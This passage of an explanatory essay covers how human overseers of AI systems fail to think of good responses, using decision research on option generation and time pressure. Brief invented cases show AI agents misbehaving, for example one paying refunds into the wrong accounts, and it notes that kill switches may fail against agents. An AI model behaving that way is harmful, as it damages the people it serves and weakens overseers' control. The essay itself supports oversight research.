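# Option generation failures in human oversight of AI decisions

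## What is option generation, and why does it limit human oversight?

Option generation is the process by which a person recalls or works out possible actions before choosing one. Psychologists have studied it since at least the early 1980s, in tasks as different as easing a parking shortage and finding a chess move. It matters for human oversight of AI, where an overseer is a person with the authority to check, change or stop what an AI system does. Overseers can choose only from the responses they think of or that someone shows them, so however carefully they choose, they will miss the best response if it isn't among these.

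In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) define human oversight as the means by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Their main worry is what long use of AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own, using software tools) does to the attention and skill of the people watching them. Option generation is a narrower matter. An overseer can be alert, skilled and rightly suspicious, and still think of only two responses when a third would have been much better.

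### What counts as an option

Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, define an option as a mental representation of a candidate for goal-directed action. In other words, an option is something a person thinks of as an action they might choose, and it need not be possible. Someone who thinks of going to see the *Night Watch* tomorrow, not knowing that the museum will be closed, has generated an option with zero feasibility.

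The reverse case, in which an action is open to a person who never thinks of it, matters more for oversight. Kalis and colleagues call such an action a possibility rather than an option. *Practical Imagination and its Limits* describes a broader sense of "option" that covers any course of action physically open to the agent, and *Options as mentalia* (2026), a conference abstract in philosophy, describes that sense as widespread across the decision sciences. The mental sense is the useful one here, because the problem is that overseers may not think of actions they could take.

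The EU's AI Act gives an example of the gap. Article 14, as published by the European Commission, requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to decide against using the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to intervene or stop it safely. (The deadline for the main group of stand-alone high-risk systems is now 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.) These actions are possibilities in Kalis and colleagues' sense, but whether any of them is an option for a given overseer depends on what that overseer has in mind at the time.

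*Options as mentalia* adds the condition that the person must believe the action is feasible for them. An action can therefore fail to become an option because the person never pictures it, or because they picture it and dismiss it as beyond them. The abstract does not discuss AI oversight, but the same distinction separates a reviewer who never thinks of asking for a safety copy from one who thinks of it but assumes the approval screen does not allow it. A reminder might help the first reviewer, but the second needs to learn what the system permits.

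The considered set is the options a person has in view when choosing, whether they remembered them, worked them out or read them off a screen. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953) already used one symbol for all the behaviour alternatives open to an organism and another for the subset it "considers".

Options also come at different levels of detail. Kalis and colleagues give the example of a person planning a holiday, who first chooses a rented cottage over camping or a cruise, then weighs France against Germany. "Approve" and "reject" are similarly broad options. Many of the better answers to an AI agent's request are probably more specific, such as approving the action for one folder only.

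### Acting, explaining and choosing

Hypothesis generation means thinking of possible explanations for an observation. Researchers have sometimes conflated it with option generation, and Kalis and colleagues object that an explanation is not something a person can decide to do. The two still interact. The psychologist Charles Gettys, in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (1983), used the example of a car that will not start on a cold morning. If the battery is weak, rolling the car down a hill may start it. If the driver is wrong about the cause, the car will still not start and the driver will be worse off, stuck at the bottom of the hill. An overseer of a misbehaving AI system runs the same risk, since a wrong explanation leads them to think of the wrong actions.

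*Evidence for Dynamic Consideration Set Construction in Open-Ended Problems* (Nelle and Cushman, 2022) divides many decision problems into generating a set of options, evaluating them and choosing the best. There is some evidence that generating and choosing draw on different information. *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them* reports nine experiments with 3,972 US residents. Participants brought a few candidates to mind using cached values, which are stored estimates of how good an action is that take little effort to use. They then used a different form of value to choose among the candidates. If this holds for overseers, whom the experiments did not study, a response that has usually worked will come to mind more easily than one that suits only the case at hand.

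Kalis and colleagues accept that the steps may overlap in practice, with some evaluation already happening while a person is generating options. They present their definitions as conceptual analysis, with few empirical findings to support them. Kolodny (2013), in *Option generation in decision-making research*, agreed with the definitions but pointed out that they explain what option generation is, not how people do it. The definitions also exclude fully automatic behaviour, so under them a person who clicks "approve" by reflex has neither generated options nor made a decision.

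### Why decision theory took the list as given

Most decision research starts after the options have been generated. In a report on six years of work for the US Office of Naval Research, Gettys complained that decision theorists usually began with fully structured problems, in which somebody had already specified the possible actions, the states of the world and the outcomes. He thought this was probably a "historical accident". Modern decision theory came out of economics in the 1940s, with the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, when psychologists had little to say about how people structure problems.

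Gettys made one exception for decision analysts, who help clients with hard choices and do try to draw the structure of the problem out of them. But the analysts had settled on techniques that seemed to work, with almost no research into the thinking involved, and Gettys noted that Howard Raiffa, a leading figure in the field, had said he wanted to "duck" the question of how people develop problem structure. Simon is arguably a second exception, because he used a separate symbol for the considered alternatives, though he too said that no theory predicted the order in which people examine them.

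Gettys objected that a decision is optimal only relative to a model of the situation. If the model leaves out good actions, the best choice within it can still be a poor one in practice. Optimising such choices might therefore be less useful than finding out how complete people's models are. His own experiments, in which students proposed remedies for a campus parking shortage, gave him reason to doubt that these models are very complete.

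The habit has lasted, partly because experimenters have more control when they fix the options, as Kalis and colleagues observe. More than thirty years after Gettys's report, Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015), in *Option generation in decision making*, still found that researchers had put very little effort into studying how people generate options, compared with how they choose in fully specified problems.

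### Three kinds of overseer

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person may oversee AI by approving a plan, confirming a transaction, stepping in while the system is running or investigating an incident afterwards, and that each position comes with different information and a different delay. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer chains of actions, and recommends structured human decisions at defined points. It helps to distinguish three roles. The cases below are invented, and the times are rough orders of magnitude, not measurements.

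A *reviewer* judges individual AI actions or outputs. For example, when a coding agent asks for permission to delete some old backups, the reviewer has between a few seconds and a few minutes to decide, often with other requests waiting. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review quality can fall when requests are too frequent or reviewers are under time pressure.

An *incident responder* acts after an AI system has begun, or may have begun, to cause harm. Suppose a customer-service agent has been paying refunds into the wrong accounts since midnight. The responder has minutes to hours to decide whether to shut the agent down, cut off only its access to payments, or do something else. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that traditional tools such as emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective against AI agents, particularly when an agent has done something irreversible.

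A *deployment gatekeeper* is a person or body that decides whether, to whom and on what terms an AI system is released. For example, a company's release committee might learn that a new model is much better than expected at finding flaws in software, and have days or weeks to decide what to do about the scheduled launch.

All three can be under time pressure, meaning a real or perceived shortage of time. Either can occur without the other. For example, a responder may feel rushed after the damage has stopped, and a committee with three weeks left may act as though it had one afternoon.

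### The limiting argument

Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, put the central argument in terms of experts. Experts may be better than other people at evaluating actions. But if the best solutions never occur to them, the value of what they choose cannot exceed the value of the best action they did think of. Simple arithmetic makes the point exact. Write u for the value an action would really have if the overseer took it, whatever the overseer believes about it. Then:

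total loss = [u(best available) − u(best considered)] + [u(best considered) − u(chosen)]

The first bracket is the generation loss and the second is the selection loss. "Best available" means the best action open to the overseer, including any they have not thought of. Neither loss can be negative. The middle term cancels, so the two losses always add up to the full gap between what the overseer did and the best they could have done.

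We can return to the backup request and assign invented values to its options. Deleting the backups frees some storage but risks losing data that somebody needs, so approving the request is worth 20. Rejecting it is safe but leaves the storage problem unsolved, so that is worth 40. Approving it after the agent has copied the backups elsewhere is worth 90.

| Options the reviewer considers | Choice | Generation loss | Selection loss | Total loss |
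|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve, reject | reject | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| approve, reject | approve | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| approve, reject, copy first | approve | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| approve, reject, copy first | copy first | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reviewer in the top row judges perfectly but still loses 50. Better training in weighing risks, more information about the value of the old data, or a second opinion on whether to approve or reject would not reduce that loss unless it happened to make the reviewer think of the third option. The reviewers in the two middle rows both lose 70, but for different reasons. More accurate judgement could eliminate the whole loss for the one who saw all three options, but no more than 20 of it for the one who saw only two.

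Good judgement can help indirectly. In Simon's model, a person looks for an alternative that meets some standard and may search further if none does. A reviewer who accepts anything worth 30 will stop at "reject", while one who requires 60 will find both options inadequate and may keep looking until the safety copy comes to mind. But the gain then comes from considering more options, and Simon recognised that people may instead lower their standard when satisfactory alternatives are hard to find.

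Adding options also carries risk. *Candidate Set Size and Voting Behavior* (2026), a study of elections, describes the standard benchmark, in which a longer list cannot lower the best value people can reach if they can evaluate every option without effort. But people with limited attention may simplify and overlook attributes that matter. In the formula, a longer list can never raise the generation loss, but it can raise the selection loss. For a tired reviewer, the rise in selection loss might outweigh any fall in generation loss.

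The decomposition is only subtraction, so it holds for AI overseers as well as parking committees. It can't be used to tell how large the generation loss usually is in AI oversight. If overseers nearly always consider a near-best response, the loss is small and the argument, though valid, hardly matters.

### How this differs from automation bias

Much of the concern about human oversight is about automation bias. The European Commission's text of the AI Act describes this as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on an AI system's output. Mitchell and colleagues describe people accepting a system's suggestions, even wrong ones.

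Automation bias can occur even when the reviewer sees every option. Suppose the backup agent recommends plain deletion, and a reviewer with all three options on the screen goes along with it. The generation loss is zero, and the whole loss of 70 is a selection loss. Now suppose a different reviewer distrusts the agent, checks the request carefully and rejects it, but never thinks of making a copy. That decision involves no automation bias, but the loss is still 50. The two failures can also occur together, if a machine's recommendation keeps the reviewer from thinking of other responses.

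Reducing over-reliance does not necessarily help reviewers generate options. A warning against over-reliance might lead a reviewer who sees only two options to reject the request instead of approving it, which would cut the loss from 70 to 50 but no further. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that evaluations of oversight measure how good people's interventions are, as well as whether they detect problems. The backup case supports this recommendation, because the reviewer who rejects the request would get full marks in an audit that counted only wrongly approved deletions.

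## How many good options do people miss when they have plenty of time?

A reviewer who never thinks of the safety copy might be in a hurry, so studies of people with no deadline help show whether haste is the whole explanation. The fullest evidence comes from the University of Oklahoma, where Gettys and his laboratory spent three years in the early 1980s giving people open-ended problems and measuring how many good solutions they missed. These people were not overseeing AI, so the results can only suggest what overseers might miss.

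### The parking problem

Gettys's team asked students to imagine that they represented the student body on a parking committee at a university that was short of parking. The students wrote down any action that came to mind, good or bad, and could take as long as they liked. In a second problem, a Canadian friend needed somewhere to live but had run out of money and credit, could not borrow more from relatives, and could not work under US immigration rules. The two problems gave very similar results. The team later published the work in a journal as *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987).

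A raw count of ideas would have been misleading, because car parks on two different streets would have counted as two ideas. The team therefore pooled everyone's answers and sorted them into a tree. Its limbs were broad kinds of solution, such as building new facilities. Each limb divided into branches, such as building a high-rise car park, and each branch into twigs, which were small variations on the same idea. A second group judged which actions were feasible, and a third rated how useful those would be. Gettys called the tree a lower-bound estimate of the available options, because more participants would have added more ideas.

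The typical student produced 11.2 actions. Of these, 4.4 had a value above zero and about 2.5 scored above 45 points, on a scale where the best action scored 100. The tree contained 25 actions above 45 points. Gettys chose that cut-off because it was near the middle of the range, and reported that other cut-offs would lead to similar conclusions. These were the ten actions with the highest ratings:

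| Action | Rated value | Students who thought of it |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the trolley and CART transit systems | 100 | 7% |
| Build a high-rise car park | 77.5 | 63% |
| Put more small-car spaces in student car parks | 60 | 7% |
| Have employees park at Lloyd Noble and take the trolley | 60 | 3% |
| Build car parks around the city and shuttle students in | 57.5 | 3% |
| Cut the price of parking stickers for carpools | 55 | 10% |
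| Advertise the advantages of bicycles and motorcycles | 55 | 7% |
| Offer more afternoon and evening courses | 51 | 10% |
| Give students some of the service-vehicle parking | 50 | 3% |
| Use extra areas around fraternities for overflow | 50 | 10% |

Only 7% of students thought of the action that the raters valued most. The high-rise was the one good idea that most of them had, and the student newspaper was publicizing it heavily at the time, so many of them may have remembered it from an article rather than worked it out themselves. Students almost always thought of building more spaces, but only 37% thought of any way to use the existing spaces better.

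### What the missing options cost

Although the students missed nine good actions in ten, the generation loss depends only on the best option each student had in view. We can estimate it roughly from these figures. A student who thought of the high-rise but not the trolley lost 100 − 77.5 = 22.5 points. At least 30% of students thought of neither, so the best action on their lists was worth at most 60 points and they lost at least 40. The average loss across all students comes to at least 26 points out of 100. Gettys did not report this average, which assumes the ratings are accurate.

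The estimate could be too low or too high. The tree was incomplete, so the best available action may have been better than anything in it. But when people rate dozens of actions, the top-rated one probably owes part of its score to luck, which exaggerates the loss from missing it. Gettys's team repeated the analysis using each rater's scores separately instead of the group's median. The results varied considerably but still supported the general conclusion that students' lists were poor.

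Their analysis went beyond the best option. They ranked a student's actions from best to worst and added up the values one at a time. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the values in that order, the score for the student's best k actions is:

S(k) = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ

They then compared S(k) with T(k), the same sum for the best k actions in the tree. At k = 1, the gap between the two is the generation loss. Suppose a student's only worthwhile ideas are the high-rise, cheaper stickers for carpools and more evening courses. The student scores 77.5 points after one action, compared with 100 for the tree, and 183.5 after three, compared with 237.5. After ten actions, the student still scores 183.5, compared with 616 for the tree.

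The big gap at ten actions matters much more to a parking committee, which can adopt several remedies together, than to a reviewer who will answer a request in one way. Gettys cautioned that the sum only approximates the value of a whole collection. For the reviewer, the parking data suggest a loss of perhaps a quarter of the achievable value, which is serious but much less alarming than "2.5 out of 25".

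### Paying people to think harder

About 20% of the actions in the first study were impractical or fanciful, so the students might have done better if they had tried harder or aimed for quality. Gettys's team tested this with cash bonuses. They told one group to aim for quality and offered up to $1.00 for each action. They told a second group to aim for quantity, and it earned about $0.50 for each action. They offered a third group no bonus and asked it only to avoid frivolous ideas and minor variations.

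The group offered bonuses for quality scored about the same as the group offered no bonus. The group offered bonuses for quantity did somewhat better, but neither bonus group differed significantly from the no-bonus group. All three again produced two or three good actions out of at least 25. It also made little difference whether the team built the tree by hand or with statistical clustering, or whether students or parking experts supplied the ratings.

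This makes laziness an unlikely explanation, at least for rewards of a dollar or less per idea. An overseer may have far more at stake, but the students in the first study worked until they chose to stop, and caring more about the answer might not have helped them realize that they had stopped too soon.

### Why people stop too soon

When the students in the incentive study had finished, the team asked them how many good solutions they had failed to think of. A few realised that the possibilities were almost endless, but the median answers in the three groups were between 2.5 and 3. In another Oklahoma study, participants estimated that they had missed four or five reasonable actions, when the true number was at least 20. Gettys compared the problem to high blood pressure, which patients don't notice, and said people were content with lists that should have worried them.

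His explanation is that both mistakes come from the same search of memory. To judge how many ideas are left, people repeat the search that has just stopped producing any. Since little comes to mind, they conclude that little is missing. If this is right, having plenty of time does not guarantee a long search. The students could have continued as long as they liked, but they stopped when they felt finished. A release committee with three weeks to decide might likewise feel finished after an afternoon.

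People also fail to notice gaps in other people's lists. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into categories, usually with a branch for "all other" problems. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, found that people were "quite insensitive" to what had been left out. For example, a tree for a faulty machine might attribute 30% of failures each to power, fuel and wiring, and 10% to everything else. If an experimenter deletes the wiring branch, a person who sees only the shortened tree should put "all other" at 40%. People typically set it too low.

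Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for this. People might be unable to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or give answers that depend on how credible they found the story accompanying the tree. The evidence suggested that difficulty thinking of causes was a broad problem, and that uncertainty about the branches sometimes made it worse. This fits Gettys's account quite well and comes from different researchers using a different task, although that task involved generating explanations rather than actions.

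### The twelve graduate students

One group in the Oklahoma research did produce nearly complete lists. Engelmann and Gettys wanted to study experts, so they asked 12 graduate students in experimental psychology how their department could keep attracting talented graduate students, a subject the students knew first-hand. Sessions lasted from 20 minutes to more than two hours, and the students then had another week to think. By the end of that week, they had produced an average of 26 distinct actions each, and ten of the 12 had thought of the highest-rated action, giving students more money.

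Expertise may explain this result, but the experiment had no comparison group because undergraduates knew too little about the department to attempt the task. The researchers had also built the tree from the same 12 people's answers, so their good coverage of it was less surprising. The researchers therefore gave the graduates the problem of the penniless Canadian, where their training was of little use, and compared them with 12 undergraduates. The graduates still did much better, covering an average of 5.0 of the tree's six limbs and 8.0 branches, while the undergraduates covered 3.2 limbs and 4.9 branches.

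The two groups also took the Alternate Uses test, in which people list as many uses as they can for common objects. It measures divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. The graduates, whom the department had selected partly for their creativity, had a median score of 56.2, compared with 30.0 for the undergraduates. Engelmann and Gettys concluded that divergent thinking, and probably not expertise, explained the graduates' success.

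The supporting correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Scores on the test correlated at 0.43 and 0.49 with two measures of performance on the Canadian problem, but Engelmann and Gettys calculated these correlations across both groups together. The graduates did better on every measure, so any other advantage they had could have produced similar correlations. Age probably doesn't explain the graduates' lead, since it barely correlated with performance among 60 people in an earlier experiment. The graduates were paid five dollars an hour while the undergraduates received course credit, but the incentive study suggests that this mattered little.

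Even so, both groups gave similar estimates of how many reasonable actions they had missed. The median estimate was four among graduates and five among undergraduates, although the undergraduates had missed far more.

Del Missier and colleagues later found better evidence that divergent thinking matters. They gave 141 undergraduates three problems, including one about parking in an Italian city. They also tested the students' memory, reasoning and mental control, and measured divergent thinking by asking for uses for objects such as a brick. For the parking problem, memory, reasoning, mental control and knowledge of the subject together explained about 6% of the variation in how many options the students produced. Adding divergent thinking raised this to about 25%. The students had only six minutes per problem, so the study provides little evidence about what people miss when they have plenty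 of time.

It does complicate Gettys's explanation. If people produced options mainly by retrieving them from memory, those with better memories should have produced more, but there was little sign of this. Gettys's own model also allowed for people who recall nothing useful to compare their present situation with their goal and look for something that would close the gap. The explanation of overconfidence can still hold, because people who estimate how many options they have missed by the same process they used to produce them will tend to underestimate the number, whatever process they use.

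These experiments don't settle whether experts produce better lists of options. The graduates were experts on one problem and strong divergent thinkers on both, so the experiments could not separate the effect of expertise from that of divergent thinking. Engelmann and Gettys recommended comparing experts with non-experts of equal divergent-thinking ability. The answer would affect whom an AI company appoints to a release committee.

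### Does a pooled list ask too much of one person?

The comparison with the tree is arguably unfair to the students. Many people contributed to the tree, and other people judged the value of each action, so a student who saw the whole tree might have dismissed most of the 25 "good" actions.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, avoided this problem by letting each person judge what was missing from their own list. They studied objectives, the things a person wants a decision to achieve, whereas Gettys had studied actions. In their first study, MBA students imagined that they had not yet chosen a business school and listed every objective relevant to the choice. They then saw a master list of 28 objectives, ticked those that mattered to them, and marked which of these they had already written down.

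The 62 students who completed the task correctly listed 7.4 objectives on average but ticked 13.6 on the master list, including 7.6 that they had not listed themselves. When they ranked their ten most important objectives, 71% had failed to list at least one of their top five, and 10% had failed to list the most important one. These students had made the same choice in real life. Bond and colleagues report similar results in two further studies, one with students who were choosing a summer internship at the time.

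People are more likely to think of the objectives that matter most to them, although they still miss some important ones. The students had missed 56% of the objectives they ticked, so if importance had made no difference, their top five would have included about 2.8 that they had missed. The actual average was 1.4. For the top ten, the expected number was 5.6 and the actual average was 4.0. Students may have ticked some items, such as "availability of electives", because it is easy to agree that a plausible item is relevant.

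In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), the same researchers identified two causes. People do not think broadly enough about the range of objectives, and they do not think deeply enough to list every objective within the range they do consider. Gettys's distinction between limbs and branches is much the same, but applies to actions. People who forget an objective can also miss options, because they have no reason to look for ways of meeting it.

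This answers the complaint that strangers decided which options were good, but it does not show that longer lists lead to better decisions. The evidence on that is mixed. Del Missier and colleagues found that students who produced more options tended to have a better best option in the problems about raising funds for a charity and saving energy at home, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.31. In the parking problem the correlation was only 0.05. The number of options did not correlate significantly with the quality of the option students finally chose in any of the three problems. People may lose part of the benefit when they choose, and a short list may sometimes be enough.

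### Beyond students

Most of this evidence comes from university students, who had no power over parking and would not have to live with a bad policy for long. Gettys was aware of this problem, and two of his laboratory's studies included people with relevant jobs. In one, mechanics from the university motor pool and undergraduates who knew something about cars suggested causes for a malfunction. The mechanics averaged 3.36 causes per problem and the undergraduates 3.43, while the pooled lists contained 17.8. In the other, professional curriculum advisers and students listed subjects that someone might be majoring in, based on courses that person had taken. The advisers' lists included the correct subject with a probability of 0.51, and the students' lists with a probability of 0.48. A complete list of the reasonably likely subjects would have included it with a probability of 0.91.

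Both tasks involved generating hypotheses, so they show that experience does not always help people think of explanations, but they did not test whether it helps people think of actions. The closest thing to a test in a real organisation is a case study by Bond and colleagues, in which 12 executives at a large technology company separately said what they thought the company's objectives should be. They showed the same pattern of omissions as the MBA students.

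Gettys asked for sceptical researchers to repeat his experiments on other tasks, because results from a single laboratory might reflect that laboratory's biases. In AI oversight, the parking results probably apply best to deployment gatekeepers. Gettys thought that structuring a problem matters most when it is not routine and no standard procedure exists. A committee deciding what to do about a model with unexpected hacking skills faces that kind of problem. A reviewer who sees forty similar requests a day has more routine work, and may already know most of the responses worth considering.

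## What does time pressure do to the options people think of?

A reviewer who knows every response worth considering still has to think of the right one before the request expires. The claim that time pressure narrows people's options can mean that they think of fewer options, that they miss good ones, which raises the generation loss, or that they make a worse final choice. People can think of fewer options without the other two effects if the missing options are all poor. Their choice can also get worse while the list stays the same, because they have less time to compare the options.

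Participants in the experiments below chose dinners, watched football clips or investigated simulated crimes. None oversaw an AI system, so all the claims here about overseers are extrapolated from other tasks.

### How fast options come to mind

People who are recalling items from memory produce them quickly at first and then more slowly. Arnould, in *cumulative recall function*, an entry in a thesaurus of memory research, cites a 1944 paper by Bousfield and Sedgewick for this pattern. Psychologists often model it as:

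n(t) = N(1 − e^(−λt))

Here n(t) is the number of items recalled after t seconds, N is the number the person could eventually recall, and λ is the rate at which the person recalls each remaining item. With N = 10 and λ = 0.05 per second, a person recalls 3.9 items in ten seconds and 9.5 in a minute. Recall slows because fewer items remain, so the first item takes two seconds on average and the last takes twenty. Rohrer and Wixted (1994), in *An Analysis of Latency and Interresponse Time in Free Recall*, found that the gaps between recalled items grew in this way, as a simple function of how many were left.

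N counts only the options a person can retrieve from memory. A reviewer who has never come across the idea of a safety copy will not recall it if given more time, but might think of it if given more time to reason about the problem.

Rohrer and Wixted also treat the average recall time as a measure of how broad the search is, which has an awkward implication for deadlines. Suppose a second person can retrieve 20 options, but their search covers twice as much and so takes twice as long on average, which makes λ 0.025.

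| Time allowed | Person who can retrieve 10 | Person who can retrieve 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 seconds | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 30 seconds | 7.8 | 10.6 |
| 60 seconds | 9.5 | 15.5 |

The second person thinks of only half an option more than the first in ten seconds, but six more in a minute. If the model is right, short deadlines cause the greatest loss of options among people who have the most to retrieve.

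The model describes recall, though, and thinking of options is only partly recall. Del Missier and colleagues found little sign that students with better memories produced more parking options. Morris, Phillips and colleagues tested the effect of time more directly in a pilot experiment for *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, the study of cached values described earlier. They asked 599 people what they would like someone to cook them for dinner, and gave them between 5 and 25 seconds to answer. Afterwards, participants listed every food that had come to mind. They reported 3.7 on average, and each extra second added 0.036. Increasing the limit from 5 to 25 seconds therefore added about 0.7 of an option, compared with almost five on the curve with N = 10 and λ = 0.05.

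The values in the curve are only illustrative, but the gap is large enough to suggest that another factor was involved. The participants were choosing a meal, not listing as many as they could, and many probably stopped thinking once they found one they liked. A deadline after that point would not have reduced the number of options they considered. The figure is also rough, because participants reported from memory and could list no more than eight foods.

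### What comes to mind first

The generation loss from a deadline depends on the order in which options come to mind. In the backup request example, with invented times, the reviewer thinks of "reject" (worth 40) after two seconds, "approve" (worth 20) after three, and "copy first" (worth 90) after fifteen. A ten-second deadline causes a generation loss of 50, and a twenty-second deadline causes none. A colleague who asks for copies every week might think of "copy first" within a second. The ten-second deadline might shorten the colleague's list too, but the generation loss would still be zero.

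If people recalled options in an order unrelated to their value, a person on the first curve would have a 39% chance of recalling the best of their ten options within ten seconds. People generally do better than that. *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviews research across the cognitive sciences and concludes that people by default consider actions that are both likely to occur and generally valuable. *What Comes to Mind?* reports similar results for quantities. For example, when people give the first number that comes to mind for how many hours of television a person could watch in a day, their answers mix what they think is usual with what they think is good.

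The options that come to mind quickly can be ones people usually like rather than ones that suit the situation. Morris and colleagues asked people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid seeds, moist foods and anything that needed much chewing. The 185 participants in the analysis had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. Of the foods that came to mind, 66% were ones they liked more than average in ordinary life, and 13% were ones they liked less. Only 49% were better than average for someone with those restrictions, and 33% were worse. However, 85% of the final choices were better than average for the situation. Participants took the surgery into account when choosing, but they could choose only from the foods they had thought of.

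To rule out the explanation that there are simply more likeable foods than unlikeable ones, the researchers trained people to associate each month with a random number of points from 1 to 12. They then asked them to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and told them the points no longer mattered. Months that had been worth more points still came to mind more often. The effect was modest. Across three experiments, the odds that someone would think of a month were roughly 25% to 40% higher if it had been worth 12 points rather than 1.

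Morris and colleagues found that people kept thinking of foods they liked even when asked which meal they would *least* like someone to cook them. They did this over six times as often as people looking for their favourite meal thought of foods they disliked. An overseer who needs to find the most damaging thing an AI agent could do next might likewise think of ordinary, acceptable actions first.

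*People's thinking plans adapt to the problem they're trying to solve* (Ongchoco, Knobe and Jara-Ettinger, 2024) gives some evidence that people are more flexible than this. Participants saw an unfinished block puzzle and six pieces. Larger pieces could earn more points, but only if they fitted, which participants had to check by rotating each piece in their heads. The researchers asked participants which pieces they had thought about. They also timed later choices between pieces, because people decide faster about pieces they have already rotated. Participants usually started with the pieces that looked most valuable, but when it was more useful to find the bad pieces, they started with the ones that looked poor.

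The results may conflict because the puzzle pieces were all on the screen, where their size was a visible clue to their value, whereas people had to recall the dinners from memory. People may find it easy to look for bad options among those they can see, but much harder to recall bad options from memory. If so, a reviewer could search a displayed list for dangers fairly well and still struggle to think of them unaided.

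The usual order can still be sensible. Morris and colleagues ran simulations in which an agent had 1,000 possible actions and each careful evaluation took time away from acting. As long as past value was an imperfect guide to present value, the agent did best by using past value to choose between 2 and 12 actions to evaluate. This approach does badly mainly in unusual situations, where oversight of AI is likely to matter most.

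### Actions that seem impossible in a hurry

People in a hurry are also more likely to call immoral actions impossible. Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman gave people short scenarios about someone with a problem and asked whether various solutions were possible. Some solutions were immoral, such as a mugging, and some broke the laws of physics, such as turning a hat into a candy bar. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017), half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds and the others had to wait at least that long. Those who waited called about a quarter of the immoral actions impossible, while those who hurried called as many as half impossible. One explanation, given in TheScienceBreaker's *By default people treat immoral actions as impossible*, is that people start by treating only a small subset of options as real possibilities, instead of starting with everything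 technically possible and ruling things out.

In a 2017 post on the blog Imperfect Cognitions, the researchers add that time pressure had a weaker effect on irrational actions than on immoral ones, and that judgements about what someone "could" or "might" do followed the same pattern. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, repeated the test in a registered report, a format in which researchers commit to their methods before collecting data. They found the effect again, and it varied with how immoral the action was. They had also expected what people consider possible to shift in a wartime setting, where killing a combatant is permissible, but it did not shift as they predicted.

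People in these experiments judged options that somebody else had supplied, so the results don't show that hurried people fail to think of immoral actions. The results fit best with the condition in *Options as mentalia* that an action counts as an option only if the person believes it is feasible. An overseer in a hurry might think of an unwelcome action, such as cutting off a service that paying customers rely on, and dismiss it as impossible. The analogy is loose, because shutting down a service is seldom immoral and 1.5 seconds is shorter than almost any overseer's deadline.

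### Ten seconds to pass or shoot

The most informative experiments on real deadlines come from football. In *The effect of time constraint on anticipation, decision making, and option generation*, Belling, Suss and Ward (2015) showed 21 recreational players video clips of matches. Each clip stopped just as the player with the ball was about to act, leaving only the pitch markings and the ball on screen. For half of the clips, participants imagined that they had the ball and wrote down the actions they were considering. For the other half, they took the role of a defender and wrote down what the opponent might do. They had ten seconds for some clips and no limit for the rest. Two experienced players had already listed the relevant options for each clip and chosen the best one.

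When participants were choosing their own action, the deadline reduced the number of options they thought of. Irrelevant options fell by 0.70 standard deviations, while relevant options rose by a negligible 0.17. On average, participants thought of the best option in 1.76 of six clips with the deadline and 1.48 without it, and chose it in 1.33 clips with the deadline and 0.90 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

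With a sample of only 21, the estimates are imprecise. The reported test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the first difference from about half a clip worse with the deadline to one clip better. The deadline could therefore have made players miss the best option in around 8% of clips without the experiment detecting it. A larger loss is unlikely, though, and the averages were better with the deadline.

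These players usually failed to think of the best action. They missed it in about three out of four clips with unlimited time and in seven out of ten with ten seconds, so the deadline did not cause most of these failures.

Belling and colleagues had expected the deadline to make choices worse. They suggest that ten seconds may have been too long, or that pressure does less harm in football, where it is normal, than in games such as chess. Earlier researchers found that even chess grandmasters blunder far more often when they have less time. With the deadline, players who thought of more relevant options chose the best one more often (r = 0.63), which suggests that relevant ideas still mattered under pressure. Without the deadline, there was no relationship. Since the researchers tested many correlations on 21 people, this result needs repeating.

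When the participants predicted an opponent's move, the deadline again reduced the number of options, from 1.92 to 1.70 per clip. This time irrelevant options fell slightly more than relevant ones, but the difference was not clear. Accuracy barely changed. Time pressure may therefore reduce options more selectively when people choose their own actions than when they predict someone else's.

Musculus, Ruggeri and colleagues ran a larger version with 97 boys aged 6 to 13 from a professional club's academy in Germany (*The ecological rationality of children's option generation and decision making*, 2017). The boys had either 7.5 or 30 seconds per clip, and the final frame stayed on the screen. Two coaches rated the quality of the options from 0 to 10.

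| | 7.5 seconds | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Options per clip | 1.84 | 2.59 |
| Quality of first option | 4.99 | 4.45 |
| Quality of final choice | 4.75 | 4.16 |
| First option chosen | 78% | 71% |

With less time, the boys thought of fewer options and made better choices. Take-the-first, the rule of choosing one of the first options that come to mind, would predict this in a familiar game. Under both time limits, the final choices were slightly worse than the first options, so when boys changed their minds, they tended to switch to a worse option.

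Even the boys' *first* options were better under the short limit, which is odd because a first idea presumably came within a few seconds either way. Knowing that time was short may have sharpened the boys' attention. The clips could also explain the difference. The researchers assigned nine clips to each time limit, and if every boy saw the same nine under the short limit, those nine may have been easier. The coaches' ratings also agreed only moderately, and any option that just one coach had thought of scored zero, which could penalise an unusual but good idea. The study is good evidence that a short limit did not hurt these boys, but weaker evidence that it helped them.

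### Feeling hurried with time to spare

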